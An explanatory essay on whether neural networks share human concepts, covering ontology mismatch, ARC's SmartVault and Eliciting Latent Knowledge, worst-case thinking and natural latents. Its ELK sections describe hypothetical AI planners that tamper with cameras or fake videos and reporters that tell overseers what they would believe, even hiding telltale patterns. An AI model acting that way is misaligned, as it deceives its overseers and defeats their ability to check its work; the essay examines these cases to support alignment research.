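# Do neural networks converge on human concepts, and how much does that reassure us about AI ontologies?

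## Ontologies, representations and the question at issue

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, billions of them or more in the biggest systems. A training procedure adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the network does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The network learns which distinctions to draw during training. Its builders don't write them in by hand, and have to find out afterwards what they are.

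Some researchers think that neural networks built by different teams, with different designs and training data, come to describe the world in much the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that this similarity grows as networks become more capable, and that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This matters to AI safety, the field that tries to make sure advanced AI systems do what people intend. If those systems will use concepts that people can recognise, safety methods need not handle every alien way of describing the world that a theorist can imagine. Researchers disagree about whether convergence among networks supports that conclusion.

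### What an ontology is

In AI research, an ontology is the set of concepts or variables that a mind or model uses to describe the world. Two ontologies can cover the same facts without sharing any variables. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a simple example with an imagined AI that guards a diamond. A person tracks one variable, the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The AI's model may instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what occupies that point. None of these variables is the diamond's location, but the translation is still short, because it only requires finding the points that contain the diamond and checking whether they lie in the vault, in the pack or somewhere else.

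An ontology mismatch is a difference large enough that human concepts have no easy counterpart in the AI's model. The AI might work at a lower level than people do, with atoms where people see solid objects. It might work at a higher level, forecasting the course of a society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to any individual's beliefs or wishes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier possibility, in which the AI's variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones, and a person might not even recognise them as abstractions. Finding what corresponds to a given human concept inside an AI's world model is called ontology identification.

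Mismatch is a matter of degree. John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, points out that a human concept might have a faithful translation into the AI's internal terms, but a very long one. Instilling that concept in the AI would then require very high precision, and a small error would produce a different concept.

### Why a mismatch matters for safety

People state goals, instructions and questions in human concepts. These statements can have their intended effect only if the concepts refer to something inside the AI.

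Goals were the first case that researchers worked out in any detail. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that uses classical physics to model the world and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. Later the agent replaces its model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so its old goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one. If U scores the states of the old model, and φ maps states of the new model to states of the old one, then U(φ(s)) gives a score to any new state s.

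De Blanc tried this on a toy example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc used a program to search for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that would make the two models' predictions about the effects of moving and what the agent would see match as closely as possible. The best result mapped the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old inner positions. Under the translated goal, only the right-hand end has value, as common sense would suggest. But the example was easy because the two corridors have almost the same structure. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that it would not be computationally feasible for large ontologies.

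When an AI learns its own model of the world, the programmer may not even know how to begin defining a goal in terms of that model. The LessWrong reference entry *Ontology identification* shows this with an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems precise, since diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds with four other carbon atoms. If the AI's model listed each atom's type, with carbon as type 6, and its bonds, a programmer could count the type-6 atoms with four type-6 neighbours. But suppose the model can be any program that predicts the AI's camera feed well. The programmer can read the predicted pictures, because they are in the camera's own format, but the rest of the program is in an unknown format, and no general rule leads from its contents to an amount of diamond. Rewarding the AI for pictures of diamonds would not solve the problem, because the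 easiest way to get those pictures is to take control of the camera.

Fixing the format in advance doesn't help much either. An AI that could only consider worlds made of classical atoms would still have to explain the results of quantum experiments. The entry suggests it would conclude that a giant computer, made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the camera. Its goal would then refer to diamonds in the imaginary world around that computer.

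The same problem affects instructions and questions. Wentworth considers an extreme case, which he does not expect, where human concepts cannot be translated faithfully into the AI's ontology. An AI that aimed to keep humans around would then act on its own category of "humans" and might fill it with things that no person would count as human. It could not reliably follow instructions either. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, would yield rough correlations that break down in new situations. Even corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from people, would be unattainable unless the concept were natural enough to translate.

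A system that learns what people value by watching them also has to account for their concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's values from their actions, and shows that a program that ignores the person's concepts can get the values systematically wrong. As an invented example, suppose someone walks the long way round a field because they think the hedge is solid, when it has a gap. A program that assumes they know about the gap will conclude that they enjoy the walk. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

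### Representations and how to compare them

Researchers can record a network's activity but cannot observe its ontology directly. When a network receives an input such as a photograph, its units respond to different degrees. The list of these responses, written as numbers, is a vector, and this vector is the network's representation of the input. Huh and colleagues write a representation as a function f that assigns a vector f(x) to every input x.

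Comparing two networks' vectors number by number makes no sense, because the third unit of one has no particular relation to the third unit of the other, and the networks may have different numbers of units. Here are two invented networks, A with two units and B with three, and their vectors for three photographs.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (6, 3) | (2, 5, 4) |
| Dog | (6, 0) | (4, 4, 2) |
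| Lorry | (0, 6) | (−4, 2, 4) |

We can also compare the networks by how close each one puts the photographs to each other. A common measure of closeness is the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results. For cat and dog, network A gives 6×6 + 3×0 = 36, and network B gives 2×4 + 5×4 + 4×2 = 36. In both networks, the inner product is 18 for cat and lorry and 0 for dog and lorry. So the two networks arrange the three photographs in exactly the same way, with the cat much nearer to the dog than to the lorry, even though their vectors look unrelated.

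The full table of such pairwise values is the network's kernel, and representational similarity is the degree to which the kernels of two systems agree. (Huh and colleagues call this "representational alignment", which is easy to confuse with the alignment of AI with human intentions.) Real networks never match exactly, so researchers score the similarity, for instance by counting how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both. Convergence means that this similarity rises as separately trained systems become larger or more capable. Researchers can compare brains in the same way, using recordings of neural activity in place of the network's vectors.

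A high score does not establish that two systems share an ontology. A kernel describes how a system arranges one chosen set of inputs, but not which variables the system computes with or how it would arrange other inputs. Two networks could arrange a thousand holiday photographs identically and still differ in whether they group a diamond with a perfect glass copy, if none of the photographs showed such a copy.

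### Typical-case and worst-case standards

How much convergence would be reassuring depends on the standard we expect a safety method to meet. Engineers use two different standards, sometimes on the same piece of equipment. The first is a typical-case standard, which requires a method to work on the systems and situations that there is reason to expect. For example, an engineer who has to get messages across a data link despite electrical noise measures how often the line corrupts a bit, then adds enough redundancy to repair errors at that rate, with some margin.

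A worst-case standard demands that a method work in every situation its designers can consistently describe, however unlikely. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) uses an example from cryptography to explain why assuming the worst can be sensible even when it is unrealistic. A cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message, although on most days nobody is listening. A scheme that keeps messages private under total surveillance will also work under less, whereas a scheme designed for less may fail when surveillance increases. If no scheme works, the cryptographer has learned that somebody must protect the line by other means.

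In AI safety, the choice is largely about how far to rely on facts about neural networks. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) observes that most techniques for preventing serious misalignment depend on what networks happen to learn and how they generalise. He looks for methods that would work however those facts turn out, but he discards a story about how a method could fail if it contradicts something known about the world. Evidence about the concepts networks learn could therefore matter even to someone who plans for the worst case, provided it is strong enough to rule a story out rather than just make it less likely.

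Shlegeris distinguishes training from a search by an adversary. If an adversary is searching for the one bad option among millions, the rarity of bad options is no reassurance. In his view, the procedure that trains a network is not an adversary, so the risk that it produces a dangerous network depends on how common such networks are. By that reasoning, figures on how often networks develop alien concepts are relevant to the risk. They are less reassuring once a trained system is itself searching through plans, because the search may find the rare case in which its concept differs from the human one.

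### The inference in five steps

The argument from convergence to reassurance goes like this:

1. Separately trained networks converge with one another.
2. They also converge with humans.
3. The cause is the structure of the world, so the convergence will persist as AI systems become more capable.
4. The agreement covers the concepts that matter for safety, and it holds when a system optimises hard for a goal stated in those concepts.
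5. Therefore safety methods can drop some of the worst-case demands.

Huh and colleagues argue for something close to steps 1 to 3. Step 3 is also close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world has compact summaries that many kinds of mind will learn. Steps 4 and 5 go well beyond a hypothesis about representations.

Each step can fail separately. Networks might agree about the broad arrangement of things but differ in the details, so step 1 would hold only weakly. They might also agree with each other but not with people, just as nearly all computers add in binary although hardly any person does. Step 3 would fail if today's networks converged because they learn from the same human photographs and writing, or because they share a basic design. Such convergence could be real and still disappear in the first systems that learn mostly from their own experiments.

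Step 4 contains two claims. The first, about coverage, is that a system could share people's concepts of electrons and lorries but lack their concepts of harm or consent. In a reply to Wentworth's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk, expects roughly this pattern, with some agreement about the natural world and much less wherever a concept depends on the mind that holds it. The second, about pressure, is that two concepts of "diamond" that agree on every stone in a jeweller's shop may differ on the object a powerful planner finds when it looks for the easiest way to satisfy one of them.

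Step 5 could fail even if all the earlier steps were true. A network could contain a concept without anyone knowing where it is, and without the network's answers and actions depending on it.

Rejecting one step does not undermine the steps before it. Someone who accepts steps 1 and 2 but rejects step 3 has no guarantee about future systems, but still has some reason to expect recognisable concepts in networks trained with today's methods. That may satisfy a typical-case standard, but it does not satisfy a worst-case one.

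## The case for planning for the worst case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Paul Christiano founded, has made the most developed argument for a worst-case standard. Its first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, deals with an AI that has worked out something important that its outputs do not reveal. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as closely related to ontology identification. A method that has to work for any model an AI might form also has to work for alien ontologies, however rare they turn out to be.

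### The SmartVault

In the diamond example of Christiano and colleagues, the AI runs a building called the SmartVault, whose many sensors and machines are too complicated for the owner to operate. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

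The ratings depend only on what the video shows. If a plan swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, the predicted video still looks perfect. The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think that is sensible, but they call any success "at best an empirical contingency", because sophisticated enough plans may defeat the extra cameras too. They would also rather the owner didn't have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

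They propose to use information the predictor already contains. It could not predict what a hacked camera will show unless its internal activity somehow reflected the hacking. So they add a reporter, a second output that reads this activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, for instance when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

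### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues set up a simple test case to find out what the reporter might learn instead. In it, the predictor makes inferences using a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, with rules for how probable each variable's values are given the variables that point to it. People also use a Bayes net, but with different variables.

One possible reporter is the direct translator, which works out the value of each human variable, such as the diamond's location, from the variables in the predictor's net. Another is the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Four invented cases show where the two differ.

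| Case | Predicted video | Diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Open theft | Robber leaves with diamond | No | "No" | "No" |
| Clumsy tampering | Photograph taped over the lens | No | "No" | "No" |
| Skilled tampering | Diamond on pedestal | No | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label the first three cases correctly, so the training data consists of cases like those. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels. The two reporters have the same loss on these cases, so the data doesn't determine which one training will produce. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes and the direct translator doesn't.

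A reporter that is a human simulator makes the vault no safer. The planner will favour any plan that deceives a person well enough, and the reporter will confirm that the diamond is there.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for better training methods by playing a game. A builder proposes a method. A breaker then describes a situation, including how the predictor and the people reason, in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The builder can argue that this story is inconsistent or that the method would still succeed, but otherwise has to propose a new method. The builder cannot dismiss the story as improbable. If a predictor could work the way the breaker describes, the method must not fail there, "regardless of how likely that is".

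The breaker wins only if the AI understands the question, has the information to answer it correctly, and still gives a plainly wrong answer. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. It should say yes, unless someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike. It doesn't have to settle trick questions, such as whether an object assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry. The method has to handle any ontology the AI might have, but only for questions about ordinary things.

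The builder first improves the training by collecting labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then reveals what happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would now make mistakes. But the breaker can describe one that imitates an ideally thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a person could invent. That reporter passes the training but fails later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows.

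The builder could next have AI assistants teach people the missing science. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest. The breaker can still reply that a network may learn some things through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its numbers during training, much more easily than anyone could explain them. A network that predicts how proteins fold might take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

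In imitative generalisation, the last proposal in this series, a program searches for the changes to people's Bayes net that would best help them predict the videos. People then use the new net to label the hard cases. This could work if the changes added facts about transistors and left "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the best net has no variables for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the videos very well but could not use it to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

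That is the ontology mismatch counterexample, and it brings the builder back to the original problem of matching human concepts to an unfamiliar model. Christiano and colleagues compare this problem to receiving our universe's program from the aliens who are simulating it. After a few years' study, people might find the part of the program that corresponds to everyday life, and the match might be obvious once they saw it. But Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognise the right match in any model.

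### When honesty is the simpler policy

If better data cannot separate the two reporters, a preference for simplicity might, but it may become less reliable as the predictor grows. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. But those definitions may get longer as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

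Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine inhabitants who see only the number of living cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and who think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object. As the patterns get larger, the translator grows in proportion, but the inhabitants' rules about objects grow more slowly, so past some size the human simulator is simpler than the translator.

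If networks form variables close to human ones, the translation into human concepts stays short, and a preference for simplicity should favor the honest reporter. The same preference could produce the human simulator if the variables are alien. Even a short translation might not be enough to favor the honest reporter, because a good predictor needs a model of how people behave, and the human simulator could reuse that model instead of building its own.

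Another approach is to look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose that after some innocent-looking action, the AI tampers with the camera 49% of the time and really saves the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. People don't understand the action and give each outcome a 1% chance. The direct translator outputs 49% and 1%. The human simulator outputs about 25% for each, because the diamond looks safe half the time and a person would consider the two explanations equally likely. Its answers also show tampering and saving almost never occurring together, since either one is enough to explain the video, whereas independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time.

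Training could penalise this pattern. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers to hide the pattern. Christiano and colleagues consider that reply far from conclusive, and they think some consistency check might still favour honest reporting.

### Whether human concepts might be natural ones

Christiano and colleagues did not assume that an AI's concepts would be alien. They thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter would most naturally answer by translating the predictor's knowledge into human language. They also doubted that the textbook mismatch, in which an AI thinks in atoms and people think in solid objects, was very likely.

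In 2021, Christiano and colleagues had little evidence about real systems. Researchers who looked inside large language models could recognise some structures but not many others. The models might have been using mostly human concepts that nobody had found yet, or they might have been processing some information in alien ways and would become harder to understand as they became more capable than people. Christiano and colleagues called the optimistic stories plausible, but worried that they might be "lacking in imagination". Their case for worst-case work therefore requires only that nobody knew enough to rule out alien AI ontologies.

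### Reasons to assume the worst

One reason to plan for the worst case is that a method which depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could work well until the systems can, and then fail quickly. Researchers may find it hard to study such a failure in advance, because the systems that would show it do not exist yet, and rapid progress would leave little time for repairs. A method that depends on networks having human-like concepts could fail in the same way, because researchers can measure the concepts of today's networks but the method would have to work on later ones.

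The second reason is that planners search through many options, so the rarity of bad ones offers little protection, as Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. If, hypothetically, one plan in a billion produced a flawless fake video, a planner that picked plans at random would almost never choose one. A planner that compared a trillion plans would find about a thousand, and it would choose one of them if their videos looked better than any an honest plan could produce. The planner could do this without any intent to deceive, because it only looks for videos that people would rate highly.

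Worst-case research can also be faster. In *My research methodology*, Christiano points out that it is often easier to think of one story in which a method fails than to establish how the method behaves in practice. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is the second-simplest assumption, after assuming that the problem never comes up.

Examining the stories closely also rules out bad ones. Christiano considered an AI that predicts everything, including people, by simulating atoms. This turned out to be impossible because the computer running the simulation would also have to simulate itself. He replaced it with an AI whose model is simpler than atomic physics but still alien to people, and he could not find a contradiction in that story.

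Shlegeris also gives some less dramatic reasons, such as the possibility that a terrorist might join the team that labels the training data. He thinks this is unlikely, but he suspects there are a hundred equally plausible dangers and that removing them is worth some people's time. He also argues that extra work makes the most difference where the chances of success are about even, so someone who is fairly optimistic should prepare for a world that turns out worse than they expect. These are reasons for choosing what to work on, and they aren't evidence that things will go badly.

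In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of serious failure. He also gave perhaps even odds that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only practical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and practical research to go on in parallel. A failed search could still be useful if it identified hard cases that experimenters could watch for.

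If Christiano and colleagues had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice, they would use much less demanding methods. They would train many reporters in different ways and distrust any plan if even one reporter reported tampering. They think this could plausibly work in practice for ontology identification, but they expect it to break down for models large enough to run learning or planning processes of their own.

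### The objection that nobody will build such a system

No real network is a tidy Bayes net or simulates the world atom by atom. The rules of the game would reject a training method that fails in the breaker's invented worlds, even if it would work on every system anyone will ever build.

Christiano and colleagues agree that real systems will be messy, with shortcuts and separate models for different situations. But they expect some of the reasoning in these systems to resemble inference in a Bayes net, and they would find it strange if a reporter could handle the messy system but not the simple one. Christiano adds that he has seen no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. Although a bigger, messier network is more likely to contain some neurons that people can understand, people are less likely to be able to understand every part of it. Messiness might postpone the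 problem. In a deliberately simplified example, a method that fails above a billion parameters in the tidy case might last until a trillion in a real network.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the test cases are too simple, but it is less convincing against the complaint that the breaker can give the predictor any variables at all. People who expect networks to learn human-like concepts think that the world, or the way people train networks, makes some variables much easier to learn than others, and their view doesn't rely on messiness. John Wentworth's answer to the problem makes this argument.

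The method partly allows for such an answer, because facts about networks can still rule out a failure story. When a commenter on *My research methodology* asked how plausible a failure story has to be, Christiano replied that plausibility is a spectrum and he saw no need for a firm line. He aims to reach the point where the only remaining stories are obviously and completely implausible.

### What correct feedback can guarantee

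*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument about the two reporters with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a node for each variable in a situation, including the AI's decision and its reward, and arrows that show which variables influence which others. Arrows into the decision show what the AI can observe.

One diagram, M\*, represents the world as it is, and another, Mᴬ, represents the world as the AI believes it to be. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y has the value y, and honest if y is the value that Mᴬ makes most probable, given what the AI observes. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal makes an honest call that is not truthful.

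Their first result is encouraging. If the AI's observations are enough to settle the answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always right, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Developers cannot see an AI's beliefs, but rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones. In practice, though, they can only reward answers they believe are true.

Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an AI learns to predict the labels. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, such as always missing one kind of bug, the AI must reproduce them to get the best possible score. Friedl and colleagues prove that every AI that gets this score is an evaluation simulator, their general version of the human simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the AI cannot predict them.

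Suppose the engineer labels everything correctly during training but would be fooled by code written to hide its faults. Reporting the truth and reporting what the engineer would conclude then work equally well throughout training. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy with no preference between equally capable AIs may produce either policy, so even perfect feedback cannot guarantee honesty.

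The impossibility theorem rules out certainty that training will work, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. It might not apply to strategies that inspect a network's internal activity or have a built-in tendency towards the honest reporter. Only evidence about real networks can show whether gradient descent has that tendency.

Friedl and colleagues also set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so the risk they identify would remain even if networks shared every human concept. They add that without this assumption, it may be hard even to define an honest answer, because the question could be about a variable that has no counterpart in the AI's model.

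## The optimistic view: the world supplies the concepts

In ARC's game, the breaker can give the AI any variables that predict the videos well. John Wentworth thinks the structure of the world leaves much less choice. He expects minds that have to predict their surroundings to mostly settle on the same summaries of them, and these summaries to roughly match the concepts people have words for.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

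Wentworth calls this view the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), he splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
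- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.

A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, we only need the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth's explanation is mostly physical. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about where they started grows with every collision, until nobody can say where a particular ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so they are the only facts about the starting state that still help with predictions later.

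The argument extends from physics to minds because most minds need to predict similar things. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but it can ignore the movement of each hair, because noise swamps the effects of that movement before they reach the mouse. An animal or robot with quite different aims would have the same reasons to track the cat's position and ignore its hairs.

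Language also provides some evidence. Children can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. They must have divided the world into likely candidates before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share abstractions, but much weaker evidence about minds in general, because people also share a brain design and a way of life.

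Wentworth regards the hypothesis as empirical. He planned to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate which information survives at a distance, and see whether people would recognise it. He also planned to train networks in simulated worlds with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the networks. The ideal result would be a standard tool that finds the abstractions in any environment. In 2021 he thought researchers did not yet have the tools to run such tests.

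### What follows if it holds, and if it fails

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that this hypothesis accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. If it basically holds, a strong AI's ontology can express most human concepts faithfully, in translations that aren't extremely long. Instruction-following, corrigibility and interpretability would then be possible in principle. He would consider a 99% probability of doom "entirely reasonable and justified" if the hypothesis basically fails.

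He expects the hypothesis to hold, though he put about 10–20% on Yudkowsky being basically right that it fails.

Wentworth is optimistic about concepts but doubts that present training methods will reliably point an AI in the direction its builders intend. He hopes, among other things, to find a suitable concept inside a trained system and redirect the system's search process towards it. Researchers need to know what they are looking for to do that. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (Wentworth, 2024) adds that the things people value are latent variables, unobserved quantities in people's models of the world. For example, the owner of the SmartVault cares about the diamond, and the camera footage is only evidence about it.

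### When one agent's concept must exist in another's model

Two models can make identical predictions and still have completely different internal structures, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out what else must be true to guarantee that a concept in one model has a counterpart in the other.

In one thought experiment, two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be photographs of a room taken an hour apart. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Each also uses a latent variable to explain why the observations are connected, but their latent variables may be quite different.

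A latent L mediates between the observations if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

In other words, L accounts for the whole connection between them. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls. The first batch helps us predict the second only when we don't already know the bias.

A latent is redundant if each observation is enough to work it out:

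L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across patches of a picture of its frame, since any one patch shows it.

A natural latent is both mediating and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate it very precisely from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the detailed state of one portion gives us almost no further information about the state of another portion some distance away.

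Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any mediating latent M determines any redundant latent R. Suppose it didn't. Then for some value of M, R could still take at least two values, say red and blue. Since X₁ and X₂ each determine R on their own, X₁ could take a value that implies red, and X₂ could take a value that implies blue. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so both could happen at once. R would then be both red and blue, which is impossible.

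The main theorem applies when Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" part follows directly, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, so his determines hers. For the "only if" part, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once we know X₁, we can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which makes it redundant.

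Requiring Alice's latent to mediate rules out empty answers such as a constant, which is a function of anything Bob could use but explains nothing.

Only Alice's latent has to be natural. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, people could in principle check their own concept without looking inside the AI. Bob's model could be as alien as any ARC's breaker might propose, provided it fully explained the connection between the observations. This guarantee holds in the worst case, but only for concepts that pass the check.

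### A clean signal and a noisy one

Two invented examples show how the theorem works and how easily its conditions fail. Suppose a lamp in a room is equally likely to be on or off, and let B be a bit that records whether it is on.

In the first case, X₁ and X₂ are sharp photographs. Each shows exactly whether the lamp is on, along with grain that is independent of the grain in the other. B is redundant because either photograph alone determines it, and it mediates because the lamp is the only thing the photographs have in common, so B is natural. Bob may have no concept of a lamp and might describe the room by the current in its wiring or by a list of photons, but if his description explains why the photographs agree, it determines B.

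In the second case, X₁ and X₂ are readings from two cheap sensors. Each sensor reports B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the other. B still mediates, because the errors are unrelated. But it is no longer redundant. We can measure the remaining uncertainty by its entropy, which is zero when we know the answer and one bit when the answer is a coin toss. After we see X₁, the entropy of B is

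H(B | X₁) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

Bob can now use X₁ as his latent. He makes the same predictions as Alice, and his latent explains the connection between the readings just as completely, but it is wrong about the lamp one time in ten. No function of Bob's latent recovers B, so the guarantee fails.

Collecting more readings largely solves the problem. If each observation consists of 25 readings instead of one, a majority vote is wrong about once in six million cases.

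| Each observation contains | Does B mediate? | Uncertainty about B after one observation | Does Bob's latent have to determine B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sharp picture of the lamp, plus grain | Yes | 0 bits | Yes |
| 1 reading, wrong 10% of the time | Yes | 0.47 bits | No |
| 25 readings, each wrong 10% of the time | Yes | About a millionth of a bit | Very nearly |

Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same kind of grouping. They treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two observations of 500 rolls each, because one roll gives little information about the die's bias while 500 rolls give a good estimate. This also suggests which human concepts AIs are most likely to share. A chair affects many patches of light, so almost any sizeable part of the evidence shows that it is there. A concept that depends on one faint clue, like the single cheap sensor, is less likely to be shared.

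### How often natural latents exist

Two observations have an exact natural latent only if each determines some shared quantity with certainty and they are independent given that quantity. This condition is so demanding that even a little noise can break it. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives an example in which X₂ is a copy of a random bit X₁, except that 1% of the time a fresh coin toss replaces it. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but because every combination of values is possible, both observations determine only a constant with certainty, and there is no exact natural latent.

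The theory therefore depends on approximation, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results hold approximately when their conditions do. If a latent M mediates with error ε₁, and each observation leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about a latent R, then M leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R.

One example uses a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches, so by the theorem it determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits. In the example with two cheap sensors, the same formula gives a limit of 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless because B contains only one bit.

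Allowing approximation doesn't always solve the theory's problems, either. *Two classical answers* also considers pairs of measurements that follow a joint bell curve, as the heights of fathers and sons roughly do. As the two measurements become nearly identical, the simplest latent that mediates perfectly still has a redundancy error of about half a bit for each measurement. A compromise between mediation and redundancy can bring both errors down to about a fifth of a bit, but never to zero.

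Researchers have also had to work out which kind of natural latent to look for in data. In the strict kind, each observation is enough to determine the latent completely. In the weaker, "stochastic" kind, each observation only has to provide as much information about the latent as both observations together. Suppose a latent records the state of the lamp along with a private coin toss. We can't recover the toss from the photographs, so the latent is natural only in the weaker sense. If we discard the toss, we are left with the lamp's state, which is natural in the strict sense. It was unclear whether a strict latent like this always exists when the conditions hold only approximately.

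In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published in 2025, Wentworth and Lorell say the question matters in practice because the weaker kind is relatively easy to test for in a dataset. They also present a proof that the core always exists. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, two outside researchers, Harwood and Gillen, report spending about 20 hours working through that proof and finding a fatal flaw.

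In August 2026, Lorell proved the result with the help of language models and the proof-checking language Lean. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) reports that whenever a latent of the weaker kind exists, so does one of the strict kind whose total error is at most 1,771 times as large. Contributors soon reduced that factor to 96. A weak latent with a total error of 0.001 bits therefore guarantees a strict one with an error below 0.1 bits, which is small enough to be useful. With the original factor, the limit would have been about 1.8 bits.

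### When the AI predicts better than people

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else, so a person and an AI could satisfy this condition for tables and chairs even if the AI knew far more physics. But an AI much more capable than people will often predict better than they do.

Nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equivalent latents. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell construct a counterexample in which two agents' predictions are close by a standard measure, but their natural latents contain very different information. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* (2024) calls this the main remaining loophole, and points out that the agents could in principle settle their differences by experiment, since they expect different results. That is a reasonable answer for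 the behaviour of gases, but it helps less with events that people have never seen, such as a new way of corrupting a camera.

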